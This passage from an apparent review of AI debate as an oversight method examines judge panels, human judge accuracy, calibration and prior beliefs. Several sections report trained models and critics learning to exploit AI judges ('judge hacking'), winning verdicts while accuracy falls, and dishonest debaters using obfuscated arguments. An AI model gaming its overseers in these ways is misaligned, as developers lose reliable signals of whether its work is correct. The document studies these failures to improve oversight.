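Bob's veto works around the judge's weaknesses. Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue for choosing judges whose weaknesses differ in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), which concerns protocols that break a disputed claim into parts and debate the parts in turn. As Carro and colleagues summarise the argument, a judge's systematic errors can let dishonest debaters win, and a diverse jury may reduce that risk.

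Suppose an argument for a false answer fools 20% of the people in a pool of judges. It wins 20% of the time against one judge drawn at random, but only 10.4% of the time against a majority of three, so training reinforces it less. An argument that fools 60% of the pool wins slightly more often against three judges (64.8%) than against one (60%). Majority voting therefore reduces a debater's reward for exploiting a weakness that a minority of judges share, but slightly increases the reward if most judges share it.

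Voudouris and colleagues recognise this limit. They predict, according to Carro and colleagues, that when judges share a bias, majority voting will preserve the error and a larger panel will not help. They also leave open several questions about jury design, including whether jurors should deliberate and whether to mix people with AI judges.

Diversity also protects less against a debater that searches for weaknesses than against one that doesn't. If three fixed judges are each fooled by 10% of false arguments, and their weaknesses are unrelated, 2.8% of false arguments fool at least two of them. This panel makes far fewer mistakes than a single judge on arguments picked at random, but a trained debater only has to find arguments in that 2.8%. Voudouris and colleagues consider it crucial that a jury withstand the worst claims a debater could reach. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their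 experiments, in which debaters argued for assigned statements, measured only average performance.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) also recommends using several judges, among other measures such as revising the judges' instructions. In its experiments, models trained against AI judges that reason before answering learned to produce outputs that misled those judges. The same outputs also scored well on a widely used benchmark that relies on AI judges. This suggests that different AI judges may share weaknesses, in which case adding more judges would help less than if their weaknesses differed.

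### Training against AI judges

The training experiments of 2026 used AI judges. In an encouraging earlier experiment, Arnesen, Rein and Michael were the first to report that judges became more accurate when models were trained to win debates (*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, 2024).

Kenton and colleagues set up their experiment so that the judge would fall behind the model it supervised. The judge could solve about two thirds of the mathematics problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it, while the judge stayed the same. The researchers compared debate with a baseline in which the judge read a solution and decided whether the answer was right, without hearing from a critic. They also trained a model directly on the true answers to see how well it could do.

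In the baseline, the judge gave more and more reward even as its verdicts became less accurate. The model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, the verdicts stayed informative for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held up as training continued. Training on true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on true answers. The stability after the peak matters more than the modest two-point gain, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

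Averaging eight verdicts on each solution didn't protect the baseline, because all eight came from the same judge and shared its systematic errors. These errors also seem to have applied across problems. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than mathematical skill did. Their explanation is that a judge's exploitable errors may be much the same on every question, whereas the mathematics varies.

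Asking the judge to compare solutions didn't help either. In a preliminary test where the judge picked the better of two solutions, the model learned to exploit the judge faster than in the baseline.

Debate brought a new risk because the critic could hack the judge too. In early runs with no limit on critique length, the critic eventually won almost every debate and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless designers restrict the debaters in some such way.

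Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and keeping its replies under fifty words. The model exploited this judge sooner, but debate still did better than the baseline. When the solver could also answer the critic, accuracy came close to what the stronger judge had achieved with a shorter debate. If the conjectured threshold exists, it seems to depend on the protocol as well as the judge.

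Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, also from 2026. In that experiment, the solver's accuracy rose during training, but the critic learned to mislead the judge and the hacking grew worse. The model could already solve most of the problems at the start, and Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (words or parts of words). Kenton and colleagues think this limit was set because the problems were easy, and they consider their own harder problems the more realistic test.

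Answers can improve while verdicts get worse, because even a judge who rejects too many correct solutions can give better ones a higher chance of reward. After training, Kenton and colleagues use only the solver's first answer, so a less accurate judge is tolerable during training as long as the solver keeps improving. But organisers who want to use the same judge to settle a question cannot accept the lower accuracy.

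Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, studied what makes a judge easy to exploit, using an experiment without debates. Wang trained two small language models on school mathematics in twelve pairings with AI judges, nearly all at least as large as the model they judged. Acceptance rates rose in all eleven pairings where Wang recorded them, but accuracy on new problems never improved by more than four percentage points. In one pairing, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had described the same pattern.

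In a comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly, the larger model gained 5.4 points, so the judges had apparently held it back. The smaller model made no detectable gain even with correct rewards, so its failure to improve isn't evidence that the judges were at fault.

Wang tested the hypothesis that hacking depends on the gap in ability between the judge and the model, using two pairs of cases chosen in advance. In both pairs, the judge with the larger advantage was fooled sooner. The judge's quality had a clearer effect on how far the hacking went. Wang measured this by the rise in the share of wrong answers the judge accepted, as a percentage of the largest possible rise. For the smaller model, it was 98% with a judge of 1.5 billion parameters (a measure of a model's size), 82% with a judge of 3 billion from the same family, and 37% with one of 7 billion.

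Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training also tended to be fooled less, with a rank correlation of −0.69. But initial ability is only a rough guide. Two judges of the larger model began almost equally able, yet one ended at 98% on this measure and the other at 80%. Three judges of about the same size from different families ranged from 37% to 85%. Wang notes that twelve pairings are too few to separate the effect of the judge's ability from that of the gap. People may also not follow the same pattern. To find out how easily a judge will be fooled, organisers should probably test the judge against debaters trained on that judge's verdicts.

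### What to do with 3,000 judgements

Extra judges cost money, and training can need a great many verdicts. Irving and Askell could not rule out needing tens of millions of short interactions with people. At ten minutes each, ten million verdicts would take more than 800 years of full-time work, and a panel of three for every debate would raise that to about 2,500 years.

With a smaller budget of 3,000 judgements, the organisers can hold 3,000 debates with one judge each or 1,000 debates with three. If each judge is right 70% of the time and errs independently, a majority of three is right 78.4% of the time. If a single important decision depends on the verdict, the panel is the better choice, because it lowers the risk of error from 30% to 21.6%.

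Training is different, because the learner pools all the labels and looks for patterns that distinguish winning answers from losing ones. Random errors weaken each pattern by a factor of 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the accuracy of the labels. This factor is 0.4 for one judge and 0.568 for the panel. The number of labels needed to detect a pattern grows with the inverse square of its strength, so *N* labels are worth roughly *N*(2*p* − 1)² labels without errors:

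- one judge per debate: 3,000 × 0.4² = 480
- three judges per debate: 1,000 × 0.568² ≈ 323

The learner learns more from the larger set of less accurate labels. It does its own averaging across debates, while a majority vote discards information by recording 2–1 and 3–0 verdicts identically. Rewarding debaters with their share of the votes keeps some of that information and raises the panel's figure to about 364. Another improvement is to call the third judge only when the first two disagree, which happens 42% of the time. This gives the same verdicts with an average of 2.42 judgements each, so the budget covers about 1,240 debates and the panel's figure rises to 400.

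Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis studied this trade-off for labelled data in general in *Get Another Label?* (2008) and found that labelling the same item repeatedly can be worthwhile when labels are noisy, especially if new items are expensive to obtain. In the example here, three judges with an ordinary majority vote become better value than one once a debate costs about as much to produce as a single judgement. A debate written by AI systems probably costs less than ten minutes of a person's time, but a debate between human experts does not, so an experimenter who has paid for one has good reason to show it to several judges.

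*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that language model training is robust to erroneous rewards, as one would expect if the errors were mostly random. Systematic errors do more harm, because if most judges prefer the wrong answer to some kind of question, most labels on it are wrong, and the model learns the mistake under either plan.

### How few judgements a debate might need

Panels would be more practical if each debate needed very little human judgement, which theoretical work suggests is possible in principle. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras prove that two debaters can establish the result of a long computation with a fixed amount of human judgement, however long the computation is. The theorem covers computations of polynomial length, meaning that the length grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's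 size, and assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, ask how much of the transcript the judge must read. They define debate query complexity as the fewest bits (binary digits) a judge must inspect to decide a debate correctly. For every problem that debate can efficiently decide, this number grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. If a circuit of *s* logic gates can compute the answer, the judge needs at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits, which is about 23 bits for a million gates and 33 for a billion.

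The judge can read so little because the debaters do the searching and narrow their dispute to one small point. These results are about formal computations, though, and don't guarantee the same for debates in ordinary language. A verdict that depends on very few judgements also needs those judgements to be right, and Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras concede that the human judgements in their model are likely to be flawed in practice.

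A panel could be worth its cost when a verdict rests on several human judgements and one mistake would spoil it. Suppose there are ten judgements, each right 95% of the time, and errors are independent. All ten are right only 60% of the time. If a majority of three judges decides each one, all ten are right 93% of the time, but this takes thirty judgements in total. Tripling the number of judgements would be much harder to afford if a debate needed thousands of them.

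Kenton and colleagues expect AI models to judge most training debates, because one attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens. People would design the rules, audit the results and revise the protocol. Money for a panel is better spent on audits than on training, because an audit needs far fewer verdicts, and a wrong one could lead developers to trust a judge that the debaters have learned to exploit.

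## Experiments with one human judge per debate: how much judges differ

The case for a panel depends on how often single judges are wrong and how much they differ from one another. Most of the evidence comes from two experiments, published in 2023 and 2024, in which judges answered questions about science fiction stories they could not read.

Michael and colleagues ran the earlier experiment with 19 participants at New York University. Judges favoured the correct answer in 84% of 154 debates between human debaters and in 74% of 96 sessions with a single human consultant. If the two setups were equally good, a gap this large would appear about one time in 25. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultant sessions.

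Even a perfect judge would probably have scored below 100%. The debaters, who had read the stories, sometimes thought the answer key was wrong or the question was ambiguous. Michael and colleagues used the debaters' ratings to estimate a maximum accuracy of about 92.5%.

Consultancy did badly because human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in human consultancies. In the human consultancies, they would have scored better by giving each answer 50% and stopping at once, which scores −1 under the experiment's scoring rule.

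GPT-4, then a leading AI model, also served as debater and consultant. Judges' accuracy did not differ detectably between its debates (78%) and its consultancies (80%). GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right in 87% of the consultancies where it argued for the wrong answer but in only 74% of those where it argued for the right one.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got a clearer result with its successor, GPT-4-Turbo, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The model wrote sixteen versions of each speech, and a second copy of the model, standing in for the judge, picked the most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time in debate and 78% in consultancy, compared with 60% for judges who saw only the question and the two answers. The main test collected 953 verdicts from 21 judges on 47 questions. In half the debates, the judge could question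 the debaters between rounds. This made no difference to accuracy, which surprised the researchers.

Human judges were less accurate when the debaters were models weaker than GPT-4-Turbo, so accuracy seems to rise with the debaters' skill, at least up to GPT-4-Turbo's level. But GPT-4-Turbo is far weaker than the models of late 2026, and these experiments don't show whether accuracy keeps rising when debaters are much more persuasive.

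### How much of the spread is luck

In the New York experiment, the two best judges were right in all 36 debates they judged between them, and each judge in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. These judges look like the "superjudges" Irving and Askell hoped for, but some judges will have excellent records by chance even if all of them are equally good.

The two best judges were probably somewhat better than average. If every judge had a true accuracy of 84%, a judge who decided 18 debates would have about a 4% chance of getting them all right. At most eight people can have judged 18 or more of the 154 debates, and among eight equally good judges, two perfect records of that length would appear only about 4% of the time. If all 19 participants had judged 18 debates each, the chance of two or more perfect records would be about 20%. The calculation assumes that the two best judges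 split their 36 debates evenly, since Michael and colleagues report only the total.

The figure for the top half is weaker evidence. If a group of equally good judges each decided ten debates, about half of them would score 90% or more by luck. The actual judges decided about eight debates each on average.

Michael and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all 413 of their sessions, with a separate skill level for each judge. On the log-odds scale, judges' skill in human debates had a mean of 1.8 and a variance of 0.2, which means that a typical judge is right 86% of the time and about two thirds of judges are right between 80% and 90% of the time. A judge with 18 correct verdicts out of 18 would have an estimated accuracy of about 90%, because the model's estimates allow for luck.

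This spread is modest. A judge in the top sixth would be right at least 90% of the time, while three judges who were each right 84% of the time and erred independently would reach 93% by majority vote. Judges who read the same debate don't err independently, so a real panel would gain less. The variance estimate is also rough, because judges of human debates gave only about two dozen wrong verdicts. That is too few to rule out that judges are equally skilled, or that they differ much more than estimated.

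Judges seem to differ more when there is no opponent. By the same calculation, two thirds of judges would fall between 60% and 86% in human consultancy, and between 52% and 97% in AI consultancy. Part of this contrast comes from the model, which takes human debate as the baseline and can only add variance for the other setups. But Khan and colleagues compared their judges directly and also found that accuracy varied less from judge to judge in debate than in consultancy, mainly because dishonest consultants fooled some judges much more easily than others. A plausible explanation is that an opponent points out what a weaker judge would have missed.

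Chance explains some of the variation in that experiment too. Each judge decided about 23 debates. If every judge had a true accuracy of 88%, their scores would still have a standard deviation of about seven percentage points, and one judge in nineteen would judge every debate correctly.

A better test of skill is whether the same people do well again. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 194 online workers had 90 seconds per question to look through a story. Depending on the condition, they saw the story alone, with selected quotations, or with quotations and a short argument for each answer. Workers who were accurate in one condition tended to be accurate in the others, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.43. Each worker's score depends a good deal on luck, so the correlations between their true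 abilities are probably higher.

So judges do differ in skill, but it is less clear which skill this experiment measured. The workers could see the story, and Parrish and colleagues suspect that some were better at working out which words to search for, which would not help a judge who can't see it.

### Which mistakes a second judge could catch

Both research teams read the debates that ended in a wrong verdict and recorded the causes of each error. An error could have several causes.

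| Cause | Human debaters (2023) | AI debaters (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater used the evidence poorly | 46% | 67% |
| Judge missed a clear argument or piece of evidence | 38% | 25% |
| Judge followed a mistaken intuition | 29% | 5% |
| Judge stopped after a single round | 25% | not possible |
| Honest debater failed to answer the opponent | 21% | 26% |

A vote should help when one judge is inattentive. It helps much less when the honest debater leaves out the decisive quotation, and poor use of evidence was the most common problem in both experiments.

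Changing the rules can prevent some errors more cheaply than adding judges. Khan and colleagues fixed debates at three rounds, so judges could not stop after one. In New York, a judge who was 90% sure of an answer gained by continuing if another round would raise that confidence by just two percentage points. Judges often stopped anyway, and Michael and colleagues suspect that the time and effort of another round put them off. They suggest requiring one more round after the first, and another whenever the judge changes sides.

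The New York data also give some indication of how many questions mislead most judges, which greatly affects how useful a panel is. Some questions were debated more than once, and results varied about as much between debates on the same question as across all debates. If the question largely determined whether the judge was right, debates on the same question would mostly have ended the same way. This suggests that misleading questions were rare, but the evidence is thin because there were fewer than 1.5 debates per question on average.

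### Pooling verdicts from separate debates

Khan and colleagues collected between four and eight verdicts on each question under each protocol, and afterwards tested how accurate the judges would have been if they had voted. Every way of combining verdicts improved accuracy. Adding up the judges' stated confidence worked best and raised accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%.

This is close to what the jury theorem predicts. If six judges are each right 88% of the time and err independently, their majority vote would be right 98.6% of the time, with ties settled by a coin toss. The errors of the actual judges were apparently mostly independent.

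However, these judges were not a panel in the usual sense, because the software generated a new debate for each of them, even when the question and the protocol were the same. Khan and colleagues leave open whether the gain came from averaging out the judges' mistakes or the debaters'. Poor use of evidence contributed to two thirds of the wrong verdicts, so averaging out the debaters' mistakes probably accounted for much of the gain. Six people reading the same debate should therefore gain less.

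The questions were also unusually favourable to voting, because Khan and colleagues kept only those that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and considered unambiguous. There were 47 questions, so each is worth about two percentage points, and the difference between 95% and 98% is between one and two questions.

The result is still encouraging for organisers who use AI debaters, since they can cheaply give each judge a separate debate.

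### Choosing judges without an answer key

The 21 judges in this experiment remained from a group of 30 fluent English speakers whom Khan and colleagues hired through an annotation company at $35 an hour. The group trained for a week on 24 easy questions, learning the correct answer after each verdict. They then spent a week on 24 hard questions without learning the answers.

The researchers deliberately did not use the answer key to decide whom to keep. They dropped everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with the consensus, and everyone whose written explanations they rated as low quality. A quarter of 30 is seven or eight people, and they dropped nine in total, so they seem to have dropped only one or two people because of their explanations alone.

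Like any estimate of skill based on agreement, this one can penalise a correct dissenter. Suppose the consensus is wrong on four of the 24 questions. A judge who answers all 24 correctly agrees with it on 20. Another judge makes the same four mistakes as the consensus, plus two more, and agrees with it on 22. The second judge ranks higher despite being right only 75% of the time, and a strict cut-off could remove the perfect judge and keep the other.

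Khan and colleagues checked for this after making their selection. Ranking the recruits by accuracy gave nearly the same order as ranking them by agreement, so on these questions the consensus was a good substitute for the answer key. This is evidence that Feld's theorem about agreement can work in practice, but it doesn't show that the method is safe for questions where a skilled debater can mislead most judges. A test on questions with clear answers would not reveal that problem.

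The test was also short, at 24 questions. A recruit who agrees with the consensus 80% of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from 70% to 90% on it. Half of the questions involved a consultant. If the software assigned consultants at random, as it did in the main test, some recruits would have met more dishonest consultants than others, and would have disagreed with the consensus more often through bad luck.

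Judges' explanations could help keep a judge who correctly disagrees with the majority from being dropped, if graders looked for sound reasons, but here they mainly graded the quality of the writing. Organisers could instead read the dissenters' explanations before deciding whether to drop those judges.

It isn't known how much the selection improved accuracy, because the nine rejected recruits did not take the main test. The New York team used feedback instead. Its members met regularly to review debates that had ended in a wrong verdict, and agreed on advice for judges, such as asking a consultant for evidence against the other answer. The effect of these sessions is also unknown, because there was no comparison group without them.

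### Whether judges know when they are right

In New York, judges of human debates were fairly well calibrated overall, and better calibrated than judges of consultancies. The debate judges' main fault was overconfidence when they were nearly certain: they were right 88% of the time when they were at least 95% sure.

This could seriously distort a vote weighted by log odds. A judge who claims to be 99% sure gets a weight of 4.6, but should get only 2.0 if they are right 88% of the time. Two well-calibrated judges who are each 80% sure of the other answer have a combined weight of 2.8, so they should outvote the first judge, but they lose because that judge overstated their confidence.

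Khan and colleagues' judges, by contrast, were underconfident in debates. During training, the researchers had shown judges a score that rewarded honest probabilities, but many judges misunderstood it and thought the best strategy was always to claim maximum confidence. The researchers removed the score, told judges to aim for good calibration, and had them spend an hour or two on a calibration game from the forecasting site Metaculus. The interface also capped confidence at 95%, which prevented the most damaging confidence claims even if the training failed.

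A judge's confidence, even if imperfect, can show which debates need another judge. In debates where the judge couldn't ask questions, 65% of verdicts had at least 75% confidence, and these were right 94% of the time. The accuracy of the other 35% works out at about 77%. Organisers with money for a few extra verdicts would do better to spend it on these less confident cases than on adding a second judge to every debate.

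Payment also affects judges' confidence. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), judges could abstain, but some said they avoided it because they didn't like to appear indecisive. After the researchers raised the reward for abstaining and reassured judges that it would not count against them, wrong verdicts on full debates fell from 21% to 13%, and correct ones from 72% to 65%.

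### When debate did not help

Neither of the 2022 experiments showed that arguments made judges more accurate. In the one with a 90-second limit, workers did best with the story and quotations but no arguments. On the roughly half of questions with the most plausible wrong answers, they were right 68.0% of the time with just the story, 73.3% with quotations added, and 71.7% with both quotations and arguments added. Three workers judged each question separately, and their majority answers were also most accurate with quotations but no arguments.

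The arguments did influence workers, who were more likely to choose an answer if its argument was longer or had more quotations. Each additional quotation raised an answer's share of the verdicts by about four percentage points. Correct arguments were not longer on average than incorrect ones. Preferences like these cause systematic error.

Parrish and colleagues then tried to give debate a better chance of helping judges. They added a round of counter-arguments and allowed up to five minutes per judgement. They also hired 32 of 144 applicants, gave them a trial, and kept the 16 who were most accurate. These judges were right 75% of the time without arguments, 73% with arguments, and 72% with both arguments and counter-arguments. The differences were not statistically significant, so the debates did not detectably help even judges selected for accuracy.

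The protocol is a more likely cause than the judges. In both experiments the judge could look through the story, so an argument could help only if it added something to what the judge could find alone. Michael and colleagues hid the story and suggest this is one reason their debates worked. They also point out that their judges could ask questions and that their debaters always had to expect another round. But Khan and colleagues got 88% accuracy from three-round debates without questions, which suggests that hiding the story mattered most. The change in comparison also matters, since the 2022 experiments compared debate with no arguments at all, while the later ones mostly compared it with an adviser who lied half the time.

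The number of rounds is probably not the explanation. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, AI judges were equally accurate after one round and after two. The same experiments also compared debate with double consultancy, a stricter baseline in which the judge reads a separate one-sided case for each answer. Judges were still more accurate with debate, so at least for AI judges, its advantage doesn't come only from reading arguments for both answers.

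The physics debates that Barnes and Christiano organised in 2020 had a different problem. According to Michael and colleagues, most of the questions were simple but counterintuitive, and many came from the book *Thinking Physics*. A dishonest debater could build a long argument from many small steps. Both debaters knew the conclusion was false, but neither could confidently say which step was wrong. These became known as obfuscated arguments. A better judge or a panel of judges is unlikely to solve this, because they would have to find a flaw that the honest expert cannot. Michael and colleagues saw little of the problem in their own debates, where a false claim about the story usually conflicts with something in the text.

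The high accuracies of 2023 and 2024 therefore come from favourable conditions. The judges had no opinion about the stories beforehand, and the debaters could quote from a text that settled the matter. Later experiments used real subjects. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested claims about COVID-19 and again found that debate beat consultancy, but the size of the benefit depended on what judges already believed. In the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%. This was a larger gain than in many of the earlier experiments, but the judges still got about two in five questions wrong.

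## How judge competence changes with the subject and with prior beliefs

The judges in the story experiments knew nothing about the plot and had no opinion about it. On most questions that matter, judges already have some knowledge or opinions. Someone judging a debate about vaccines, for example, may have studied medicine, may be good at spotting weak arguments, and may already be convinced that vaccines are harmful. Each of these affects the verdict in a different way.

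A judge who knows the subject can check a claim without relying on either debater. A judge who is good at weighing arguments can notice when a debater dodges a question, contradicts an earlier statement or quotes a passage that doesn't support their point. A judge's prior belief about the answer can determine the verdict even if the judge weighs the arguments perfectly.

Suppose the arguments favour the true answer by odds of 4 to 1, and three judges all recognise this. By Bayes' theorem, each judge multiplies their starting odds on the true answer by 4. A judge who began at 50% ends up 80% sure of the true answer. One who began at 90% ends at 97%, but one who began at 10% ends at 31% and votes for the wrong answer, even though all three weighed the arguments equally well.

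Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes, is a separate problem. If a biased judge also started at 10% but treated the same arguments as favouring the truth by only 2 to 1, they would end at 18%. A second batch of equally good arguments would bring the unbiased sceptic to 64% and a correct verdict, but the biased judge only to 31%. A longer debate can therefore correct a wrong belief, but it takes much longer if the judge is also biased.

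Knowing about surgery is little help in judging a debate about contract law, but evasions and contradictions look much the same in both. For this reason, Irving and Askell thought that skill in weighing arguments might carry over between subjects even when knowledge doesn't. If that skill doesn't carry over, a judge's record on questions with known answers gives little reason to trust the same judge on new questions.

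### How much a lay judge needs to know

The informal computer science debates in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggest that weighing arguments takes at least some knowledge. In the debate where the lay judge chose the liar, the question was whether PP and BPP are probably equal. These are two classes of yes-or-no problems that computers can solve using random choices. BPP requires an algorithm's chance of being right to be well above one half, while PP accepts any chance above one half. The judge misunderstood the question, and skill at weighing arguments doesn't help much when that happens.

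The next debate was about how fast a quantum computer could tell whether some setting of a logical circuit's inputs makes its output "true". The judge began by asking what the terms meant. The liar claimed to have a fast algorithm, and the honest debater asked exactly what the algorithm changed at each step. Each debater could quote one sentence from Wikipedia. The honest debater used this quote to establish that the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 1, a rule the liar's numbers broke. The liar replied that a measurement after each step would correct the total, and the honest debater answered that the laws of physics also have to hold before the measurement.

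A judge can follow the last exchange with almost no quantum mechanics. The honest debater had reduced a hard question to a sum that didn't come out right, which is how debate is supposed to work. But it took an expert to find the sum, and the debate went off on several tangents first. The lay judge had to understand the question and the rule. As a simple precaution, judges could restate the question in their own words before the debate starts, and either debater could object if the restatement is wrong.

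In some subjects, even this won't be enough. If people turn out to judge some kinds of question badly, developers can give up on those questions and stop AI systems from claiming to answer them. Irving and Askell call giving up "our most powerful intervention." It only works if developers know which subjects people judge badly, so they need accuracy figures for each subject and not just an overall average.

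### The comparison with superforecasters

Irving and Askell's best evidence for a general skill of judgement comes from Philip Tetlock's "superforecasters", amateurs who forecast world events. Luck can't explain their record, because forecasters who were only lucky would have fallen back towards the average over the years. They also did well with limited time and information, and seemed less prone to cognitive biases than other forecasters.

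Superforecasters' ability could be traced to particular methods and habits of thought, and it improved with practice. Putting them in teams made them better still. Brief training in probability also made ordinary forecasters more accurate, and the improvement was still present one or two years later. If judging debates works in the same way, organisers could look for good judges, train them and put them in teams.

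Nobody is an expert in every subject that world events involve, so the superforecasters' success must come partly from habits that work across subjects. Irving and Askell note that political experts may forecast worse than non-experts, although other evidence suggests that expertise reduces bias.

The comparison with forecasting is weaker in two respects. Judges of the questions debate is meant for may never find out whether they were right, as forecasters eventually do. Half of what a debate judge reads may also come from someone trying to mislead them personally, which forecasters rarely face. Trusting the side with more specific evidence, for example, could work well in forecasting but badly in judging, because a dishonest debater can learn to supply specific evidence.

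### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* chose judges for their strong beliefs. From a pool of 650 people, the researchers selected 68, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. They first said whether a claim was true and how sure they were. Then they questioned either two AI debaters or one AI consultant over three rounds, and answered again. OpenAI's GPT-4o played all the AI roles and cited sources.

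The researchers collected 448 sessions of each kind. Judge accuracy changed as follows.

| Judges | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven percentage points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, and the researchers conclude from this that they benefited most. But about half of that gap exists because consultancy made them less accurate. Sceptics were 4.7 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

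Mainstream judges did badly in consultancy because they were more inclined to believe the consultant. Based on the published results, they ended up on the consultant's side in 78% of sessions, compared with 67% for sceptics. The groups differed most when the judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. In those sessions, mainstream judges gave up the right answer about 60% of the time, compared with 39% for sceptics. Perhaps people who trust scientific authorities are also quicker to trust an AI that cites studies, but the experiment didn't test this.

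The claims were much narrower than the beliefs used to sort the judges, which helps explain why the sceptics started out almost as accurate as everyone else. For example, one claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Someone could correctly believe that masks work and still get this wrong, or distrust masks and easily get it right. A judge's general outlook is therefore a crude predictor of their accuracy on a particular claim.

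The judges' confidence in their first answer seems to have mattered more. Debate corrected 62% of wrong answers that judges had held with low confidence (up to 40 out of 100), 50% of those held with moderate confidence, and 33% of those held with confidence above 70. The first figure appears to come from only 13 debates, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but the decline is what one would expect if firm beliefs take more evidence to overturn. Consultancy corrected 42% of the firmly held wrong answers, which isn't reliably different from debate's 33%. One disadvantage of debate for judges who are confident in a wrong answer is that it always gives them an advocate for that answer.

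Debate was much better at leaving correct beliefs alone. Mainstream judges went from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies.

Judges were overconfident after both debate and consultancy, especially when they said they were more than 80% sure. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, where lower is better. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, which is slightly worse than the debate judges but better than the consultancy judges. Khan and colleagues had found that judges in their story debates were underconfident after training in calibration. Organisers who weight votes by confidence should therefore check calibration again whenever the subject or the pool of judges changes.

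The final version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* also reports on human judges of climate change claims. Debate beat consultancy by 4% to 10% across COVID-19 and climate change. The advantage on COVID-19 was 10 points, so it was presumably smaller on climate change.

### Evaluators who expect the AI to be right

People who check an AI system's work often have no opinion about the subject but expect the system to be right. *Confirmation Bias* describes two experiments on this problem, with questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an artificial language. Few participants could have answered these questions unaided. The researchers told them that the AI model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and it was right 75% of the time.

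In the preliminary experiment, 192 people each answered four questions after chatting freely with the model. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both answers, in effect a one-round debate. Participants who didn't see these arguments were right 69% of the time, less often than if they had always accepted the model's answer. Those who did see them were right 73% of the time, about as often as the model. The extended version of *Confirmation Bias* adds that the two-sided arguments improved accuracy when the model was wrong. These are the cases that matter for oversight, because an evaluator is useful only if they can catch the model's mistakes.

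In the main experiment, which gave people far more time, 106 British freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. They gave an initial probability for each answer, saw the model's answer with its reasoning, revised their probability, and then spent about twenty minutes researching the question online without using AI. Half also received a list of research questions that the model had written to help them check its answer.

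Participants with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, no better than the model, which was right 75% of the time. The list didn't help overall, and in the first wave of participants, those who had it did significantly worse. For the twelve questions the model got wrong, the researchers asked experts whether the model's research questions would help a non-expert discover the mistake. The experts thought only 39% of the research questions would.

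Online research made participants more confident in the model's answer even when that answer was wrong. Their explanations suggest this happened because many took the absence of contradicting evidence as a sign that the model was right. That inference is sensible only if twenty minutes of searching is likely to reveal a mistake, and a layperson reading about surgery can easily miss one. The research was still of some use, since participants moved towards the model's answer less when it was wrong than when it was right.

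People in the earlier work that the researchers reanalysed probably benefited from knowing things the model didn't. On general-knowledge questions, they did best when they barely talked to the model. They sent it an average of 4.5 messages before correct answers and 5.6 before wrong ones. They may have answered what they knew and deferred on the rest. This pattern didn't appear for questions about long stories, which participants didn't have time to read in full and so couldn't already know.

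Debate might have done better here than the model's research questions, because an opponent is rewarded for finding the evidence that participants missed. But it would have to beat a stronger baseline than usual, because participants had an adviser that was right three times out of four, while the consultants in most debate experiments are wrong half the time. The researchers knew of no published experiment in which human judges had done better with any oversight protocol than with a frontier model that argued for its own answer.

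### Whether judging skill carries over

The best-known experiments with human judges leave open Irving and Askell's question about transfer, which is whether the same people judge AI debates well in several subjects. Michael and colleagues, Khan and colleagues, and Parrish and colleagues all used questions about stories, and Liu and colleagues used detective puzzles.

The main experiment in *Confirmation Bias* tested the same people on four subjects, though they checked a single AI's answers and did not judge debates. It found little sign of a general skill at checking answers. Participants' overall accuracy had a standard deviation of about four to six percentage points. If every participant had had the same 74% chance of being right on each of the 48 questions, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of up to about six points.

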